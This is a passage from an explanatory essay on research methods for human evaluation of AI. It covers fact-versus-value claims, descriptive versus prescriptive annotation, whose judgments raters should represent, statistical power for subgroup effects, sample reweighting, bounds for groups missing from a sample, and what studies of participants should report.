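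One claim in the debate experiment is that a drug showed "promising results" in early studies, and another is that people who don't know they are infected play only a "minor role" in spreading the virus. Suppose they cause 15% of infections. Someone who worries about the economic cost of testing healthy people may consider that minor, while someone with a vulnerable relative may not. If the answer key marks one of them wrong, the experiment will record a difference in values as a difference in accuracy.

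Professional fact-checkers also disagree about factual claims. Allen and colleagues hired three, who could rate each article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell. All three gave the same verdict on 49% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict on 9%. Their discussions during a trial round showed that their disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. Whether a headline is misleading depends partly on what readers will infer from it and which omissions matter, and people with different priorities may weigh those omissions differently. The correlation between the fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for others. Political articles may contain more value judgments, or the evidence about them may be harder to find.

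The crowds also did better on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. A crowd of 26 people had about a 90–92% chance of rating a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and a 74–78% chance when they were not. A crowd that disagrees with a split verdict may be wrong, or it may agree with a fact-checker whom the other two outvoted.

An experimenter can often separate fact from value by asking whether two people who accepted all the same figures could still disagree about the claim. If they could, the experimenter should split it into a factual question and a value judgment. An example is the claim that people without symptoms cause only a minor share of infections. Judges can be right or wrong about whether the share is below 20%, but whether they consider 15% minor can depend on who the participants are.

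## Written rules and the question of whose judgment counts

Splitting a claim into a fact and a value judgment also works for harm ratings. If raters judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy, instead of whether it is harmful, people who disagree about harm may still give the same answer. Whoever writes the policy then makes the value judgment.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

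*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation, where annotation means labelling data, usually to train or test a model. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a single view, which the researchers set out in guidelines. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose creators choose neither, because the labels then neither record the range of opinion nor reflect one view consistently.

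Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her boyfriend has become secretive and asks how to see where he is. The chatbot explains how to turn on location sharing in his phone's settings, says the phone will notify him, and suggests talking to him first.

In a descriptive task, the experimenter asks raters whether they personally find this reply harmful. One rater, whose friend was stalked by a former partner, says yes. Another, who shares her location with her whole family, says no. Neither is mistaken, and if 45% of the pool says yes, that figure measures the pool's opinions.

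In a prescriptive task, the experimenter might tell the raters that a reply breaks the policy if it gives steps for tracking people without their knowledge. The reply gives steps for tracking someone, but the phone will notify him, so the reply complies. The first rater should mark it as compliant even if she still finds it harmful. If she doesn't, the experimenter can count her answer as an error.

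If the policy instead forbade giving any steps for tracking a partner, the same raters, reading just as carefully, should report a violation. The verdict therefore depends on which rule the policy's writers chose, and hardly at all on who the raters are.

A third policy might forbid "facilitating controlling behaviour in a relationship". The written rule makes the task look prescriptive, but it is largely descriptive because raters have to decide for themselves whether location sharing is controlling. The two women will probably disagree as they did before.

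Raters' mistakes are easier to find if they record their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters note which guideline they applied to each item. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which evaluates the safety of chatbot replies, breaks a policy into yes-or-no questions and has an AI judge record its evidence and any exemption it applied. In the location example, a rater who recorded that the boyfriend wouldn't find out must have missed the notification. Without that record, the experimenter might think the rater ignored the rule because she disliked the advice.

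### Whether detailed rules reduce disagreement

Röttger and colleagues tested the two approaches on 60 MTurk workers in the United Kingdom, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so disagreement was likely.

They measured agreement in two ways. The first is the share of pairs of raters who gave a post the same label. The second is Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

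κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of pairs who agreed, and C is the share who would agree if everyone chose labels at random, using each label as often as the group did.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Pairs agreeing | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
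| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is only about 7 points above chance. A kappa of 0.20 implies that random labels would have agreed about 67% of the time, because one label was much more common than the other.

The control group learned only that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal feelings did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Asking for an objective judgment and supplying a short definition therefore had little effect, whereas the detailed guidelines increased agreement.

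Each group had ten men and ten women. Röttger and colleagues don't report how the men's labels differed from the women's, but high agreement within a group limits how large the gap could be. The gap would be largest if all the men disagreed with all the women on some posts and everyone agreed on the rest. The shares of men and women who called a post hateful could therefore differ by at most 12 percentage points on average in the group with 93.7% agreement, and by at most 50 in the descriptive group. The actual gaps may have been small in both groups.

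Specialists can agree even more closely. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, three experts trained on a safety policy's categories all agreed in 97.88% of cases before adjudication. Replacing one such expert with another would probably change few labels, but the figure doesn't show whether other people would accept the policy.

A longer definition doesn't always produce closer agreement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, participants received one of six definitions at random. These covered three concepts, each in a short and a long version. Among people who rated the same article using the same definition, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.39. It was 0.40 for long definitions and 0.35 for short ones.

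The long versions explained the same concept more fully and gave examples, but detailed guidelines can also settle borderline cases. The wording of the question may have mattered too, because participants rated their agreement with a statement that began "In my opinion", which invites a personal view even from someone who has just read a definition. They also judged whole articles, which give raters more to disagree about than a tweet does.

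The choice of concept had a clearer effect than length. Articles scored an average of 3.77 for linguistic bias when the definition concerned biased word choice, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Wessel and colleagues report that political orientation and attitudes to gender had effects of no more than 0.10 points. They measured political orientation on an eight-point scale, so if that limit applies to each step, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points. The experiment can't show whether the definitions narrowed the gaps between groups, because every participant was given a definition.

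Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, found that gaps depend on the guidelines. They recruited 1,013 Americans on Prolific, with nearly equal numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each participant used one of four guidelines to decide whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. The loosest guideline required only an opinionated claim, and the strictest required evidence.

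The four groups differed much more on some guidelines than on others, but the guidelines' complexity didn't explain why. Adding requirements therefore isn't a reliable way to bring groups closer to agreement, possibly because a new requirement can introduce another contested word. For example, a liberal and a conservative may both look for evidence but disagree about whether a sentence on job losses provides any.

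None of these experiments directly tests whether a detailed policy shrinks demographic gaps in judgments of chatbot replies. An experimenter could test this by showing the same replies to a demographically mixed pool, with a random half judging them by a detailed policy and the other half giving their own views. The experimenter would then compare the size of the demographic gaps in the two halves.

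### Skew among the people who write the policy

Even good guidelines leave some cases open. Röttger and colleagues point out that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation, and they recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work.

When a written policy is incomplete, a low average gap between groups of raters can hide the cases in which the choice of raters matters most. In the earlier example, graduates and others differed by 25 points over whether a reply was harmful. Suppose the same gap applies to every reply, and a policy then settles 80% of them so clearly that everyone agrees. The average gap falls to 5 points, but the gap on the remaining 20% is still 25 points, and a skewed pool can still produce the wrong majority label for those replies.

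For replies that the policy does settle, its writers' values matter instead of the raters'. Suppose 55% of the public would forbid any advice on tracking a partner, but only 40% of a company's staff would. A committee of five randomly chosen employees would vote to forbid it 32% of the time, while a committee of five randomly chosen members of the public would do so 59% of the time. The committee's decision applies to every reply of that kind, and hiring thousands of representative raters to apply the rule won't correct an unrepresentative decision.

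*RubricBench* (2026) shows how much it can matter who writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging AI responses. Two experienced people each used rubrics to compare 100 pairs of responses. They chose the response marked as better 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by an AI model. In one case the model's rubric ranked following the user's literal instructions above safety, so a reply that broke the policy passed. If the answer key reflects the same priorities as the human-written rubrics, the comparison favours those rubrics. But the same two people used both kinds of rubric, so their backgrounds can't explain the drop.

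Raters can also misread the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled each rater's labels in the DICES safety data to infer that person's standards. Some raters had judged the whole conversation when they were asked to rate only the chatbot's last reply. If one group made this mistake more often, that group would look stricter, and clearer instructions would remove the difference. The study also found systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups, which clearer instructions might not remove.

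A written policy has the advantage that people can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues consider this visibility one of the main benefits of prescriptive annotation, but it depends on the policy being published. The public saw 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators in 2021 only because a whistleblower shared them.

Developers can check a policy by comparing the labels of experts who apply it with other people's own judgments of the same items. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a dataset of AI-generated images that has both. Experts followed prescribed guidelines, and a separate crowd, balanced by gender, ethnicity and age, gave its own safety ratings. If the guidelines allow an image that most of the crowd considers unsafe, the policy may have a gap, or the company may have made a deliberate choice that it should be ready to defend.

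### What raters are for

Whether such a disagreement is a reason to change the policy depends on what the raters are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the second, evidence, raters provide independent information about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, authority, raters have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population.

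Each role implies a different target population. The table separates the two kinds of evidence, as Coyne does, because they call for different people.

| Role | Whose judgment the study should capture | Suitable raters | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' | People who can reproduce the designers' judgments | Agreement with the designers' labels |
| Evidence about facts | Nobody's in particular, since the facts settle the answer | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters, or an answer key |
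| Evidence about preferences | The community's | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Whether the sample matches the community |
| Authority | The public's | A random or representative sample | Whether the selection was fair and the designers accept the result |

When raters are used to extend the designers' judgments, an unrepresentative pool is no problem if the raters predict those judgments well. Coyne would even expect such a pool to resemble the designers. The same pool could give the wrong answer when the raters' judgments are used as evidence about preferences or treated as authoritative.

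These last two roles both call for representative samples, but they place different demands on the developer. Suppose 55% of a sample would forbid advice on tracking a partner. A developer that treats the sample as evidence can set this result aside when a better survey finds 45%, whereas one that gives the sample authority has a reason to follow its decision even while disagreeing with it. Coyne argues that raters gain this authority only if the organisation also consents to it. On that view, if a company keeps the right to ignore a panel, the panel's answers are only evidence, however representative it is.

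A developer defeats the purpose of recruiting a representative sample if it then removes people who disagree with the company's labels. Suppose 55% of the sample considers a reply harmful but the company doesn't. If screening removes half of that 55%, only 38% of the remaining raters will call the reply harmful.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, combined roles in a milder way. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI selected raters partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive. It also asked raters which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Coyne classes the project as extension, since the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But he thinks the question about cultural groups fits the evidence role better, because it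 selects people for knowledge the researchers may lack.

Coyne also warns about companies that present ratings as independent evidence or a public decision while keeping control of the outcome. The raters may then seem responsible for a harmful reply, even though the company decided what they could change.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the reply about location sharing, people who know the phone could check whether it really notifies the boyfriend, and a sample of the community could judge whether the advice is offensive. The company could choose the tone, since Coyne thinks designers have a legitimate interest in how their product speaks to users. He would give a representative group authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer.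 The group's opinion doesn't change who won, but whether the chatbot should refuse is a separate question about its role in politics.

This proposal would prevent a developer from using one convenient pool for every question. But it costs more and doesn't settle how much each dimension should count when they conflict, as when the accurate reply is also the more offensive one. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that designers can apply the same three roles to choosing the weights. This fairly answers the charge that splitting creates the problem, but it doesn't identify who should settle the conflict.

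*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes training on human feedback as survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and as content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. The paper focuses on how developers select and instruct raters, since both stages build in values.

A survey researcher has to define the population and avoid telling people what to answer, whereas a moderator is supposed to follow instructions. If a developer tells raters what counts as harmless and then describes the labels as human preferences, the labels partly measure how well the raters followed the instructions. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current practice falls short of survey standards, including in defining the population, and that outsiders cannot easily scrutinise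 the values built into the models. OpenAI did survey its raters' demographics, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the survey was voluntary, so it may not describe the whole workforce.

### Users, affected groups, citizens or experts

A developer that relies on raters' own judgments still has to decide whose to use. Users are the obvious choice for judging helpfulness, because they know what they wanted from a reply and are affected by it, but their interests can conflict with other people's. The woman in the example might be glad to learn how to track her boyfriend, who may never have used the chatbot.

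"Users" is also ambiguous. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users have half of its conversations, and 70% of these heavy users approve of a certain kind of reply, compared with 40% of other users. Approval is 43% if each person counts once and 55% if people are weighted by their number of conversations. The developer has to choose between these target populations before asking whether a sample is representative.

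There is a good case for asking a group's members whether a reply demeans them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that they are the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience of the harm. In a representative sample, everyone else can easily outvote them. If a group makes up 5% of the population, and 90% of its members but only 30% of everyone else consider a reply demeaning, only 33% of the whole population does. The majority label will be "not demeaning", which accurately reflects what most people think.

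Members of a group disagree with one another. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared how people labelled posts aimed at their own group with how others labelled the same posts. People tended to see more hate in posts about their own group, but the tendency was mild and not universal. One or two members therefore can't represent the rest, so a developer needs a sample from within the group. It can also be unclear who belongs to the affected group. A reply about leaving a strict religion affects both believers and people who want to leave, and giving either a veto could silence the other.

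Citizens have a claim to a say in the rules because chatbots can affect people who never use them, for instance by influencing elections. A randomly chosen panel would also take some power away from a small number of developers. But a majority of citizens can be unfair to a minority, and many people have no settled view on the questions a panel would face. Developers also have to decide which citizens to ask. An American panel has no obvious right to set rules for users in Nigeria, and a worldwide panel could overrule a country on matters its voters have already decided.

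Domain experts are the best judges of many factual questions, such as whether a chatbot has given a safe dose of a drug, but their knowledge doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. A pharmacist may know that a dose harms one patient in a thousand, but whether a chatbot should give that information to an adult who wants to take the risk is a value judgment. Experts can also share professional habits that their patients or customers reject. In the DICES data, safety experts were often stricter than ordinary raters. The experts can probably judge better whether a conversation broke the company's policy, but if the question is what the public considers unsafe, the ordinary raters are closer to the target population.

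## Testing whether the mix of participants could overturn a result

Once researchers have decided whose judgment a study should capture, they can check whether its participants are close enough to those people. They first specify the target population, whether the study's claim concerns a level, an effect or a label, and how large an error in the result would change a decision. For example, they could replace "Debate helps people judge AI answers", which is too vague to check, with "Debate raises the accuracy of our future reviewers by at least 5 points", and then ask which reviewers could make that claim false.

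*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that randomly assign some people access to AI, includes a template for such claims. The template covers the population and task, the estimated effect and its uncertainty, the comparison condition, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what its study supports.

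The next step is to list the participant traits that could plausibly change the result. Researchers can then test whether those traits affect it, reweight the sample to match the target population, or work out how much a missing group could change the result.

### Which traits to measure

For a checkable task, skill and language are the main participant traits that might overturn a result. The guidelines name expertise in the subject and AI literacy (knowledge of AI tools and how to use them) as the moderators expected to be strongest. They advise measuring both before assigning anyone to a condition, partly because people who have just used an AI may describe their own abilities differently. A short test is more useful than a self-rating, as the detective-story debates suggested.

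Participants' beliefs and identity matter more for a value-laden task. A study of replies about religion should record participants' faith, and a study of political replies should record their party and their views on the issues.

Mixed tasks require measures of both judges' beliefs and their skills. Suppose sceptical judges gain less from debates about vaccines than other judges do, and also read less well on average. A researcher who measured only beliefs could blame scepticism for a difference that comes from reading skill.

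Age, gender and education are worth recording and easy to compare with a census, but they often predict participants' answers poorly, so measuring them alone is not enough.

### Why a small study may find no difference

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Suppose 30 judges form two equal groups, such as native and non-native English speakers, and individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the gap between the groups' averages is

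10 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 3.7 points

A study has 80% power when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84 so that four studies in five reach significance. Here that is about 10 points. If the true gap were 5 points, the study would fail to detect it nearly three times in four, and it would need about 125 judges to have 80% power.

Luck also adds to the spread in judges' measured accuracy. If their true accuracy varies by 10 points around 75% and each answers only 20 questions, luck raises the spread in their scores to about 14 points. The study could then reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

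With only 30 judges, finding no significant difference between native and non-native speakers is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. A confidence interval is more informative. If the two groups scored exactly the same, the 95% interval for the gap would still run from about −7 to +7 points. By the bias formula for levels, a pool with 40 percentage points too many native speakers could then be off by up to about 3 points. If a 3-point error wouldn't change the decision, the researcher doesn't need to know whether the gap exists.

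Null results can be more useful when the pool is larger. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between two actions in short scenarios, with ten people judging each one. All the recorded demographic groups showed a similar tendency to choose actions that reflected a particular trait. If individual tendencies had a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of two equal-sized groups would have had 80% power to find a gap of less than 4 points. But groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios if their differences cancel out, and the researchers recommend larger and more culturally diverse samples.

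### Why differences in an effect are harder to find

It takes many more people to show that a protocol helps one group more than another. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). (An interaction is a difference between groups in the size of an effect.) Suppose N participants divide equally into two groups, half of each group gets the treatment, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. Then

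standard error of the overall effect = 2σ / √N

standard error of the difference between the groups' effects = 4σ / √N

The difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, because it combines four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, while the overall effect compares two averages, each from half of them.

The difference is also likely to be smaller than the effect itself. If debate adds 12.5 points for graduates and 7.5 for others, the overall effect is 10 points and the difference is 5. The difference is then half the size of the overall effect and has twice the standard error, so it is four times as hard to distinguish from zero. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many participants to detect the difference as reliably as the overall effect.

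For example, if each judge gives one verdict, a study needs about 700 judges to have 80% power to find that debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. It would need about 11,000 to have the same power to find the 5-point difference between graduates and others. Researchers can reduce both numbers by having each judge answer many questions or use both protocols, but the ratio stays about the same.

A study with 80% power to detect the overall effect has only about 10% power to detect a difference between participant groups that is half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. A large moderator effect in a small study therefore deserves as much suspicion as a null result.

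The ratio of 16 depends on how much the benefit of debate differs between the groups. If debate adds 15 points for graduates and 5 for others, the difference is as large as the overall effect, and the study needs only 4 times as many people. If it adds 20 points for graduates and nothing for others, the study needs no extra participants. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 4 as a general rule, which is enough only if one group gains at least about three times as much as the other.

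A skewed pool makes the problem worse. If 80% of participants are graduates, the gain for non-graduates is hard to estimate because there are so few of them, and the ratio rises from 16 to 25. Differences between groups are therefore hardest to detect in the most skewed pools, where checking for them matters most.

Current studies are far too small to test whether an effect differs between groups of participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about experiments on how access to AI changes people's performance. The 16 studies the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, mostly convenience samples recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. A study that splits 110 people equally between two conditions has 80% power only for effects of at least half a standard deviation. For the same power,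 a difference in effect between two equal-sized groups of participants would have to be about twice as large.

Researchers sometimes work around the shortage by testing each group separately. If debate adds 10 points for graduates and 6 for others, each with a standard error of 4, only the graduates' gain is significant. This doesn't show that debate helps graduates but not others, because the difference between the gains is only 4 points, with a standard error of 5.7, and could easily be chance. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, inferring a difference this way is one reason so many underpowered studies seem to find moderators. Under the guidelines, researchers should also test the difference directly and name the groups in advance.

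Small studies can still be useful for other purposes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends watching how different people work with an AI to learn how it helps them. An observer might notice that some participants never question the AI's first answer, which would suggest a trait to measure in a larger study. But according to the paper, most participants in such studies will probably be college students who are already motivated and know about AI, so observers may never see how other people struggle.

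### Reweighting the sample

When researchers can't show that groups respond alike, they can use post-stratification. Suppose an AI developer tests debate on 400 people, mostly native English speakers, but plans to hire reviewers around the world.

| English | People in sample | Share of sample | Share of future reviewers | Weight | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 300 | 75% | 40% | 0.53 | +12 |
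| Fluent | 80 | 20% | 40% | 2 | +8 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 5% | 20% | 4 | +2 |

The developer first chooses the groups and finds each one's share of the target population. Here the shares come from a hiring plan. For the general public they might come from a census, as in HUMAINE, or from a high-quality random survey if the census doesn't cover the trait. The developer then measures the gain in each group, multiplies it by that group's target share and adds up the results:

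0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

The unweighted gain is 10.7 points, so the skew in the sample added 2.3 points. A group's weight is its target share divided by its sample share, so each intermediate speaker counts as four people and each native speaker as about half a person.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points within each condition, the standard error is 2.0 points for the unweighted gain and 2.7 for the weighted gain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller groups. The gain among the 20 intermediate speakers could plausibly be from −16 to +20 points, and their answers now count for a fifth of the result. If there were only two intermediate speakers, each would count as 40 participants. The developer could merge the intermediate and fluent speakers, but that would require assuming that both groups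 gain about the same.

In *Worth Weighting?*, Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) measured this loss of precision in 92 comparisons from survey experiments on American partisan politics. The polling company YouGov supplied the participants and their weights, which ranged from almost 0 to about 8. Weighting raised the standard errors by 32% on average and reduced the number of significant effects from 65 to 52. They found no evidence that the weighted and unweighted effects really differed.

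They therefore suggest using the unweighted sample first to test for an effect, then the weighted one to estimate its size in the population. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that some groups respond differently. Agreement is less reassuring for a typical oversight experiment than for these surveys, because YouGov already chooses samples that resemble the population. Miratrix and colleagues consider claims about a population based on convenience samples "rather tenuous", even when the samples are weighted.

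Weights also can't correct for traits nobody measured. Suppose debate adds 12 points for strong readers and 4 for weak readers, and half of non-graduates are strong readers. The true gain among non-graduates is then 8 points. If 80% of the non-graduates who take online studies are strong readers, the measured gain will be 10.4 points. Giving non-graduates more weight corrects their share of the sample but leaves the 10.4 unchanged. Willingness to take online studies is even harder to correct for, because an online pool contains nobody who refuses to take them.

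Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested how well weighting works in practice. They compared answers from over 30,000 interviews, drawn from three companies' online volunteer panels, with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best weighting method reduced this error to about 6 points, removing only about 30% of the bias.

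The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographics reduced the average error by another 1.4 points, while more complex methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, where the original error averaged 22.3 points, weighting by demographics alone removed 2.9 points, and weighting by both demographics and political traits removed 11.7. But on questions about personal finance, adding the political traits made the results slightly worse. Traits that improve the weights in one study may therefore not help in another.

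Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews didn't help either. It cut the estimated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

These benchmarks are levels rather than differences, so the results are more worrying for labels and accuracy scores than for protocol effects measured within one pool. If a weighted share of "harmful" ratings could be off by 6 points, the majority label could be wrong whenever that share is between 44% and 56%. The error for harm ratings could be larger or smaller than it was for Mercer and colleagues' questions, but a researcher who has weighted only by age, gender and education shouldn't assume that the remaining error is small.

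### Putting limits on a missing group

Since weights can't help with a group missing from the sample, researchers can instead assume a plausible range for that group's effect and calculate what it implies for everyone. *Improve Sensitivity Analysis Synthesizing Randomized Clinical Trials With Limited Overlap* (2024) describes a similar approach for medical trials that exclude some patients. If m is the missing share of the target population, e is the effect in the groups that the sample covers, and x is the unknown effect in the missing group, then

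overall effect = (1 − m) · e + m · x

Suppose 30% of the target population is missing and debate adds 10 points for the rest. If the missing group's effect is between −10 and +20, the overall effect is between 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = +13, so debate still helps on average.

The calculation also works in reverse. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) discusses how large an effect the missing group would need to have to change the conclusion. Here the covered groups contribute 7 points to the overall effect, so the missing 30% would have to lose 7 / 0.3 ≈ 23 points to cancel it out. The loss needed falls quickly as the missing share grows:

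| Missing share of target population | Loss that would cancel a 10-point gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 points |
| 30% | 23 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 70% | 4 points |

A developer who needs a gain of at least 5 points should use 5 as the threshold instead of zero. With 30% missing, the overall gain drops below 5 if the missing group loses more than about 7 points, which is much easier to imagine than a loss of 23.

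The result depends heavily on the range chosen for x, which can't be estimated from the data. With no assumptions, the missing group's accuracy could change by anything from −100 to +100 points, and the overall effect would lie between −23 and +37. *Overlap violations in external validity* suggests using differences between groups in the sample to judge what range is plausible. In the table of English speakers, people with intermediate English gained 10 points less than native speakers. If the sample had no beginners, a researcher could calculate the overall effect if beginners gained 10 or 20 points less than intermediate speakers. The researcher would still have to argue that beginners differ from intermediate speakers in roughly the way intermediate speakers differ from native ones.

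The measured effect is also uncertain. If the 95% interval for the 10-point gain ran from 4 to 16, the lower limit for the whole population would be 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 instead of +4, and the study would no longer rule out a small average loss.

The same method works for labels. Suppose 45% of people in the covered groups call a reply harmful and 30% of the population is missing. The majority label becomes "harmful" if more than about 62% of the missing people would call it harmful, which is quite possible. But if only 20% of people in the covered groups call it harmful, the label can't change, because the total would reach only 44% even if all the missing people called it harmful.

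If the range is too wide to be useful, researchers can make a narrower claim. *A Generalizability Score for Aggregate Causal Effect* (2021) proposes estimating the effect only for the parts of the target population that the sample covers well. A developer could claim only that debate helps people who read English fluently, and then hire only fluent readers. A government that wants to know what the public considers harmful can't narrow its target so easily, because the people it left out would still be members of the public.

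### What a study should report

Readers can make these checks only if a study describes its participants, and many studies leave out the most important details. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 for *Who Annotates in NLP?*. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They also gave less detail about people evaluating a model than about people building a dataset. The AI model agreed with carefully checked labels about as well as people agreed with one another, so individual figures may be slightly off. The true reporting rates are probably lower, because the researchers searched for papers that emphasised human annotation.

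They recommend that every study report how it recruited people, how many took part, their expertise and language proficiency, their training and pay, and how the researchers checked quality. Studies of subjective judgments should add relevant background, such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive information that a study doesn't need. For example, researchers testing code review have little reason to ask participants about religion.

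*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. When researchers compare a model with people, it requires them to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.

*Principles and Guidelines* goes further and recommends that researchers compare the sample with the target population, both overall and within each condition. The second comparison would reveal a problem like the one in the COVID-19 experiment, where a quarter of the judges took part in consultancy but not in debate. The guidelines also recommend reporting how many people were excluded and why, and giving the results with and without those people. These recommendations draw on established practice in medicine and social science, but nobody has yet tested whether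 following them improves AI studies.

Each group's size and result are the most useful things to publish for readers with a different target population. Suppose another developer's reviewers will be 10% native, 30% fluent and 60% intermediate English speakers. The developer can use the table of English speakers to calculate an expected gain of 0.1 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 points, less than half the gain in the original sample. This figure depends heavily on 20 people and has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the developer should test more intermediate speakers before deciding.
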